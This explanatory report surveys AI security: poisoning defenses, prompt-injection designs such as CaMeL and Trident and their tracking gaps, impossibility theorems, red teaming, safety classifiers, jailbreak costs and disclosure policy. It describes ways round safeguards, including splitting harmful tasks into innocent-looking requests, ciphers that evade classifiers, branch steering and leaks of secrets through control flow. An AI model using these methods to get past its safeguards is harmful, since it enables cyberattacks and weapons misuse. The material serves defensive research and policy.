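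Suppose 25 classifiers label a picture, with 18 voting "cat" and seven voting "dog". Five poisoned training images could change at most five votes, so "cat" would still win 13 to 12, but a sixth could reverse the result. The vote therefore tolerates five added or deleted images, regardless of the training set's size. It tolerates only two altered images, because altering an image counts as deleting one and adding another.

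On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the predictions for at least half the test images against more than 500 images added to the training data. On CIFAR-10, which has small colour pictures of animals and vehicles, they could do so against only nine added images. Digits are so easy to learn that each group of training images can be tiny, which allows many more voting models.

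*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger works only on models trained on poisoned data. An image patch that also fools cleanly trained classifiers is an ordinary adversarial example, and the vote does not protect against it.

This guarantee would be very expensive for a foundation model. Souly and colleagues reliably planted a gibberish backdoor with 250 poisoned documents. Tolerating that many would take at least 501 models, and all of them would have to agree. If a developer divided 10 trillion tokens among them, each would get about 20 billion, which is enough for a model with about a billion parameters under the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The developer would have to run all 501 small models to answer each question, and an attacker could exceed the guaranteed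 limit by writing a few hundred more documents. Different models also rarely produce identical long answers, so there may be no majority.

The vote would probably withstand much more poison in practice than the proof guarantees. The proof assumes that a single poisoned document can corrupt a whole model, but Souly and colleagues found that 100 were too few to plant their backdoor in any model they trained.

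*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example in several overlapping groups. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, no method can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. If this is true, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible result, and tasks that take a lot of data to learn are inherently hard to protect.

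### CaMeL and its successors

Another approach is to assume that attackers will fool the model and to limit the damage they can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) argues that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. The leading example of this approach is CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), which builds on Willison's idea of using two models, one that plans and one that reads the untrusted text.

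Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, John.

1. A privileged model sees only her request. It writes a short program that reads the calendar, has another model format the entries, and emails the result to John.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the calendar entries.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, formats the entries. The privileged model never sees the result.
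4. The interpreter keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before it sends the email, it checks that the security policy allows this data to go to this recipient.

An instruction hidden in a calendar entry cannot add a step or change the recipient, because the program set both before the system read the calendar. Researchers call this protection control-flow integrity. The hidden instruction can still change the content of the email to John. The policy checks are meant to limit this kind of harm, for example by blocking a payment to an account number that came from a stranger's email.

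CaMeL was published without a proof that its interpreter tracks data correctly, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found gaps in the tracking in *The LLMbda Calculus*. For example, a program can set a flag, then clear it only if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, nothing touches the flag, so CaMeL does not mark it as secret. The program can then send an email to an outsider only if the flag is still set, which reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL also reruns failed programs in a loop that its tracking does not cover, and an attacker could use the failures to extract a secret one bit at a time.

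Garby and colleagues built a replacement in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved that its labels follow data through every program it can run. Their agent, Randori, resisted all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. The agent's program had marked the file's contents as trusted, which the design permits and the theorem does not protect against. Without that option, the agent blocked the attack, but one of the models completed 62.5% of the ordinary tasks, down from 75%. The proof also assumes that developers label data sources correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool.

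When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL with GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of 48 banking runs with its policy checks off and 18 with them on. They also found that about two-thirds of the attacks in AgentDojo need a tool that the user's task would never call. Planning before reading untrusted data stops nearly all of those attacks without policy checks, so a near-perfect score on the benchmark is little evidence of how well the checks work.

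The loss is much greater when the user's request makes the plan depend on the data, as in "deal with what the caterer's email asks for". *Trident* (2026) introduces the ReplanInject benchmark, where 43 of 45 tasks do this to some degree. The table shows the paper's results with GPT-4.1, counting attacks that succeed if the user approves every action the agent asks about. FIDES, a related design, plans one step at a time and hides untrusted text from the planner.

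| Design | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | ReplanInject tasks completed, under attack | ReplanInject attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.5% | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| CaMeL | 42.3% | 9.8% | 0% |
| FIDES | 25.8% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| FIDES with user approvals | 50.5% | 36.6% | 6.5% |
| Trident | 68.0% | 54.2% | 4.1% |

CaMeL completed only 116 of its 1,215 ReplanInject runs with GPT-4.1. In 574 others, its policy blocked an action unrelated to the attack because the action depended on untrusted data. ReplanInject's designers also designed Trident, and they chose tasks that CaMeL was never meant to handle, so the comparison shows the limitations of fixing a plan in advance more than how the defenses rank in general.

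Trident lets untrusted text influence the plan only through answers from a fixed list. Asking whether an email contains an invoice counts as one bit, and asking which of three known suppliers sent it counts as log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Together the answers have six possible combinations, so the email's author can steer the plan in at most six ways. If the administrator allows β bits of such answers and σ bits of feedback about whether actions succeeded, an attacker can select among at most 2^(β+σ) courses of action. Every action must also satisfy a root policy, which the administrator writes beforehand and nobody can override during the task. *Trident* includes machine-checked proofs of both guarantees in a formal model, but its developers verified only selected parts of the working code.

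The limit on influence is loose in practice. The median ReplanInject run used at least 19 bits of answers and five of feedback, and 24 bits allow nearly 17 million courses of action. An attacker would need only one harmful action that the policy permits. The root policy and the user's approval therefore provide most of the protection. No attack on ReplanInject succeeded when the evaluators assumed a user who rejects every request showing the attacker's action, but real users may be less attentive. The guarantees don't cover misleading summaries or leaks of private information. A run cost $0.10 to $0.24, compared with at most $0.045 without a defence.

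Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to restrict. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model has to write a program for screens it will never see. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with four for CaMeL on AgentDojo, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, so that the program's step for closing cookie notices clicked on it. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. A policy can block a payment to a stranger, but the coordinates of a click provide little basis for deciding whether to block it.

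### Is perfect resistance impossible?

Several theorems conclude that nobody can make language models fully resistant to attack. They rest on different assumptions, some of which fit real systems much better than others.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a model's output as a mixture of a badly behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

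P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

Even if the weight α is tiny, each sentence in the prompt that is more typical of P₋ shifts the mixture towards it. If each sentence multiplies the odds of P₋ by e^β on average, n sentences multiply them by roughly e^(βn). With α at one in a million and β = 1, about 14 sentences make the two parts equally likely. Reducing α to one in a trillion only raises the number of sentences to 28. Wolf and colleagues conclude that training that makes a behaviour rarer without removing it cannot make a model safe from prompts of unlimited length.

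Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, works much as this theory predicts. But the theorem requires every added sentence to favour the bad part, P₋. A chat model that has learned to refuse when it sees hostile messages may not meet this condition, because those messages are then no longer evidence for P₋. The theorem also does not account for filters or limits on prompt length.

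*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can detect every harmful prompt. Like the proof that some backdoors are undetectable, this one relies on cryptography. The attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle that takes a known amount of computing to solve, then hides the puzzle in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model can recover the request, but the faster filter cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one. The researchers constructed a model for the proof and acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived, so the result doesn't show that any commercial model would solve the puzzle and obey. Still, a simpler version of the attack uses a cipher that a strong model can read but its cheap filter cannot. The main theorem doesn't apply if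 the developer gives the filter as much computing power as the model or access to the model's internals, though either option costs more.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) covers defences that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. If the rewriting is continuous and leaves safe prompts unchanged, it must also leave prompts on the edge of the safe region unchanged, and some failures remain. This theorem is the easiest of them to avoid, because text changes in discrete steps, which makes continuity a doubtful assumption, and because the result doesn't apply to a system that can refuse a prompt.

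*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that no model can perfectly prevent prompt injection if it processes instructions and data in the same way and nothing enforces a separation between them. Today's language models fit that description well. CaMeL enforces the separation outside the model, by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans.

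The most general result, from *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026), concerns when a program can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one. If a model can produce any string of any length, such a program exists only if the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether an output breaks it. No algorithm can predict what every program will do, so the rule "Never write a program that would delete files when run" is not decidable, and any filter for it makes infinitely many mistakes.

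The theorem sets no minimum error rate, so a filter could make infinitely many mistakes and still be wrong extremely rarely. Real outputs also have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them and a perfect filter exists in principle, though nobody knows how to build it. Amer and colleagues add that software can enforce a ban on specified actions exactly if it observes each action of a running program and can stop it. For example, it can block every attempt to delete a file without predicting which programs will try. An agent's actions are often harder to classify, because the same payment can be legitimate or fraudulent depending on who asked for it.

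## How are deployed models tested against determined attackers?

Developers can't prove that a chatbot will withstand every possible wording of a request, so they have people and automated systems attack it before and after release, a practice called red teaming. A result of "no jailbreak found" means little on its own, because the testers could have been one beginner working for an afternoon or experts working for months who could see which safeguard had stopped them.

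### Attackers, access and stopping rules

A developer's own testers usually have the most access. Anthropic, for example, has an automated attacker called rewind-attacker, a language model that imitates a human hacker and lacks the usual refusals. It tries to get a Claude model to carry out a specific cyberattack, such as encrypting a mock victim's files, in a sealed test environment. The attacker is told when a safeguard blocks a message, and it can go back to an earlier point in the session and try another route. It gets 400 calls to the Claude model, and an automated check determines whether the cyberattack worked.

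Companies also hire outside testers, who may work for a set number of hours or requests, and some run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the flaws they find. OpenAI and Anthropic both have bounties for jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that researchers must first be accepted and sign a nondisclosure agreement. A bounty can attract ideas the developer's staff might not have had, but it is hard to tell how thoroughly it tested a model, because people who fail have little reason to report how long they tried.

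Government institutes test models too, often before release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 leading systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its red team poses as an attacker, develops jailbreaks and helps the companies fix the vulnerabilities it finds.

A test's stopping rule affects what its result means. A model that withstands 400 calls may fail after 4,000. A test that ends with the first successful attack shows how long that success took, but not how many other attacks would have worked.

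### How safety classifiers work in layers

Early chatbots relied mainly on their training to refuse dangerous requests. For the most dangerous subjects, some developers now add safety classifiers, which are separate models that screen text and block what they flag. An input classifier checks the user's message, while an output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

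Together, input and output classifiers make a jailbreak much harder to write. The attacker needs a message that looks harmless to the input classifier but that the model can still interpret and follow. The answer must then look harmless to the output classifier and still be useful to the attacker. A cipher might hide both the message and the answer, but weaker models lose much of their accuracy when they use one.

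If three layers of defense each missed 5% of attacks independently, one attack in 8,000 would get past all three. Real layers tend to miss some of the same attacks, so more attacks than that are likely to get through.

Even a simple layer of defense, such as written instructions, can help. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on plain harmful requests in seven languages, without classifiers or jailbreaks. The model answered harmlessly 94.67% of the time on its own and 99.53% with the instructions Anthropic adds in its chat application. Failures fell from about one in 19 requests to about one in 213.

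Anthropic's system, Constitutional Classifiers, is named for its "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content the classifiers should allow or block. A language model writes many examples of each kind, and the classifiers learn from them. When a new kind of misuse appears, the developer can change the list and retrain the classifiers.

Classifiers also block harmless requests. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 launched in June 2026, the safeguards that redirect some requests to Opus 4.8 triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Most of these were probably false alarms, because malicious sessions are likely to be rare. In August, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still refusing work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could also help an attacker (Constantin, *Anthropic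 loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

Hacking is particularly hard to classify because security professionals do it with permission. A company may hire someone to break into its network, and that person's messages to a model can look exactly like a criminal's. Anthropic decided to block this kind of work on Fable 5 until it could better restrict access to people it knows are legitimate. Fable 5.1 is somewhat more permissive. It will look for security flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to work from.

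In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, automated attacks on Fable 5.1 worked much better for psychological manipulation than for cybersecurity, perhaps partly because the strictest classifiers cover only a few subjects.

### 3,700 hours and one universal jailbreak

In February 2025, Anthropic put a model protected by Constitutional Classifiers online for a week and invited the public to break it. Participants had to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. They spent about 3,700 hours trying, over more than 300,000 chats. Four people got through all eight questions, but only one did so with a fully universal jailbreak.

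This was a strong result for a chatbot safeguard at the time, although hours are a crude measure of effort. Most of the 3,700 hours came from people who failed, and the person who succeeded needed only a small part of them, so a skilled attacker working alone would need far less time. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* later reported an automated attack that beat the classifiers for about $330 and 660,000 queries, using accounts exempt from bans.

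The exemption matters because an ordinary account that set off the safeguards so often would probably soon be banned. AISI recommends that developers look for suspicious patterns across many requests, since a classifier that judges each exchange separately cannot detect them. The $330 also excludes months of research. A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with AISI's help. The same attack defeated OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have added defences against it.

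### Outside tests of Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic's system card, its published report on a model's capabilities and risks, describes several outside attempts to get help with cyberattacks from Fable 5.1.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak, and no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 automated and manual prompts | Nothing an attacker could use as a weapon |
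| Gray Swan, code with known flaws | Automated attacker on 24 scenarios | The model found flaws, which the rules allow, but produced no working exploit |
| Gray Swan, questions in a chat | Automated attacker on 200 questions | Useful information on two questions, both with legitimate uses |

Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and found that one involved only finding and repairing a flaw. In the other ten, the testers split the job into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and never showed Fable 5.1 the target or the overall aim. Six of these attempts produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got a working exploit with the help of a weaker model. In three of those cases, the weaker model assembled the exploit from material that Fable 5.1 had written.

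Anthropic doesn't count these four cases as failures of the safeguards, because its policy permits each of the requests. It expects that weaker models could have done about as well without Fable 5.1's help, but it doesn't report results for the weaker model working alone, which would be the obvious check. The cases still show how an attacker can get useful help from a model through requests that the policy permits.

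Fable 5.1's classifiers caught nearly all the harmful cyber requests in a fixed set. The model was about as robust as Fable 5 against rewind-attacker, an adaptive attacker. Anthropic says it does not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust.

Fable 5.2 followed in November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model in two versions, as before. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The figures for Fable 5.1 may not apply to Fable 5.2, because a new model can respond differently to an old attack.

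### GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards on and off

Tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra show why outside testers need access to more than the finished product. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received several versions of the model on October 26, 2026, three weeks before public release. One had full safeguards, one had its biological classifiers switched off, and one had no biological safeguards.

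SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model that, with its classifiers off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. Earlier OpenAI models had refused such requests even without classifiers. SecureBio reported preliminary findings within four days, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full safeguards had refused the requests all along, so testing only those versions would have missed the problem, and anyone who got past the classifiers would have met little resistance from the model itself.

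AISI tested the same model's hacking ability with the cyber safeguards disabled. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no intentional way in. Both models found a way in and completed the exercise. The test did not measure how hard the public version is to jailbreak, but it indicates what an attacker might be able to do after a successful jailbreak.

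OpenAI also runs its own tests. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra, the previous release, has separate sections on fixed jailbreak prompts, jailbreaks over several turns and prompt injection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after GPT-6.2 Astra came out, describes model training, blocking safeguards and monitoring as successive layers of defence.

The prompt-injection tests by Kurakin and colleagues provide little evidence about whether Google's finished Gemini 4 product would help someone build a weapon, because the attackers asked only for harmless actions.

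### Do developers test for backdoors?

Red teaming of this kind is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the testers would have to find the trigger by chance. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 has sections on jailbreaks, prompt injection and the model's own misbehaviour, but none on backdoors or data poisoning.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low, which presumably includes the risk of a backdoor planted by an insider. It also considers misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts, as a backdoor's effects would, and acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. Arguing that the risk is low is different from publishing a test of how well the developer can find backdoors, including detection and false-alarm rates.

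### The price of a jailbreak

Attack success rates are hard to compare when testers make different numbers of attempts. Some testers instead measure the effort needed to break a model. For certain kinds of malicious request, AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. It takes this as a sign that the best safeguards are improving, though it also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Even the harder model may take only modest work to jailbreak, since if the easier one took an expert ten minutes, the harder one would take less than seven hours.

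FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, broke known jailbreaks down into their basic techniques and built a toolkit that recombines them automatically. It then sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much money an attacker using the toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

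| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all the areas tested, or $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

An attacker who tests candidate attacks at random will spend an average of c/p dollars to find a universal jailbreak, where c is the cost of testing one candidate and p is the share of candidates that are universal jailbreaks. If each test costs $1 and one candidate in 100 is a universal jailbreak, the average cost is $100.

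When no candidate works, the tester can only set a lower limit on the cost of breaking the model. After n failures, the chance p that a candidate works is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so at c dollars per candidate, the average cost of finding one that works is at least cn/3. A thousand failed candidates at $1 each would put that cost above roughly $333. The tester has to spend more to establish a higher limit, so a figure such as "more than $14,000" depends on the size of the test as well as on the strength of the model.

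How hard a model is to jailbreak also depends on the attacker. FAR.AI's main figures are for an attacker who puts in little effort and uses its toolkit. An expert who studied what worked could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks in some of the models. Someone without the toolkit would have to build one first, although parts of the successful jailbreaks came from public forums and code repositories that anyone could find in about 15 minutes.

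Five days after the leaderboard appeared, Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's chief executive, Gleave, wrote that a universal jailbreak had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. This is consistent with the leaderboard's results, because the leaderboard covers only attacks that the toolkit can assemble, and FAR.AI says it held some attacks back.

The difference between $58 and $14,000 would matter little to a government or a well-funded criminal group, but it might deter a lone attacker with no particular skill. That attacker could also switch to the model that is cheaper to attack, so a developer's stronger safeguards do less for public safety if a rival's model offers the same dangerous knowledge. FAR.AI adds that every weakness it found belongs to a known type of attack that other developers already defend against.

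### The jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline

In June 2026, a jailbreak led the US government to restrict a commercial AI model. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Three days later, the government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

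Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says the order gave no details, but that it understood the order to be a response to a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the method uncovered a few minor, already known security flaws. It says other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior administration official told Fox Business that the controls followed from Anthropic's reaction to the government's concerns, and that its "recklessness" had damaged the government's trust.

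Before Fable 5 launched, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. The technique in the demonstration was apparently narrow, so it doesn't contradict that result. The government still considered it serious enough to act on, which suggests that the absence of a universal jailbreak was not its standard.

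Shortly after the model's launch, a hacker also claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt. Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls after less than three weeks, and access began to return on July 1 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). That figure doesn't cover variations designed to get around the new classifier.

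The episode also led to an attempt to agree on what makes a jailbreak serious. Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a framework that rates a cyber jailbreak on four questions:

- How much does it add to what the attacker could already do?
- How many different tasks does it work on?
- How much human effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily could an attacker get hold of it?

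A critical jailbreak would score high on all four questions. A technique that only finds flaws other models can find would score low on the first, however reliably it worked. Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.

### Misuse that has come to light

Criminals and governments have used jailbreaks in real attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. To get past Claude's refusals, the attackers divided the operation into small, innocent-looking tasks and claimed to work for a security company testing its clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Claude also made mistakes, and some of the passwords it reported obtaining didn't work.

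The group used much the same approach as Trajectory Labs did in its tests of Fable 5.1. The model's refusals did not stop the campaign, but Anthropic's monitoring detected suspicious activity on the accounts, and the company banned them.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention that the terrorist group Boko Haram has reportedly trained members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and planning attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks for hacking. These cases show that malicious people use jailbreaks, but not how often, because the public hears mainly about attackers who were caught. It is also hard to know how much the models added to what these people could have done without them.

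### Reporting a jailbreak

Someone who finds a serious jailbreak may have no specific way to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer one. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, either exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws or have no such programme. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

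Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong way to handle problems such as jailbreaks, because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree and point to methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. But the "thumbs down" button in Google's product only lets users complain about a particular answer, not explain the technique behind it.

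Where bounties exist, their nondisclosure agreements may prevent a researcher whose jailbreak also works on another company's model from warning that company. Secrecy is reasonable until the developer has fixed a jailbreak, because publishing it earlier would help attackers. But Anthropic's bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants to discuss even resolved ones without the company's consent, and OpenAI's nondisclosure agreement covers all findings. The developers also judge for themselves how serious a report is, often by criteria they don't publish, and they have an interest in finding it minor.

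Anthropic's newer channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 avoids most of these problems. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement. They can also tell other affected companies, and can publish the finding once they settle the timing with Anthropic. But Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and the channel doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, rate them by a public standard, inform every affected developer and allow publication after a limited delay. They take the idea from software security, where a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University has done similar work since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws to that centre, though developers still decide whether to respond. Barton-Cooper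 and Gleave both have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and Gleave's organisation tests models for developers. However, their criticism of the bounty agreements rests on terms that the companies have published.

### Legal duties to test

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by conducting and documenting adversarial tests. The law presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose this risk. The requirement has applied since August 2025.

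Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose among job applicants, to be accurate, robust and secure to a level appropriate to their purpose. It also requires measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, and adversarial examples. It therefore deals with backdoors more directly than Anthropic's system card does, but it applies to a company's hiring software and not to a general chatbot.

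Article 15 was due to apply from August 2026. EU legislators have since agreed to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems, and to August 2, 2028 for those built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act instead requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. This lets outsiders compare a company's practice with its promises, but leaves the choice of tests largely to the company. Neither law sets a maximum attack success rate or requires testers to spend a set number of hours, queries or dollars. A developer could document a weak test and a strong one in much the same way, so a regulator would need to know the attackers' access, budget and skill to tell them apart.
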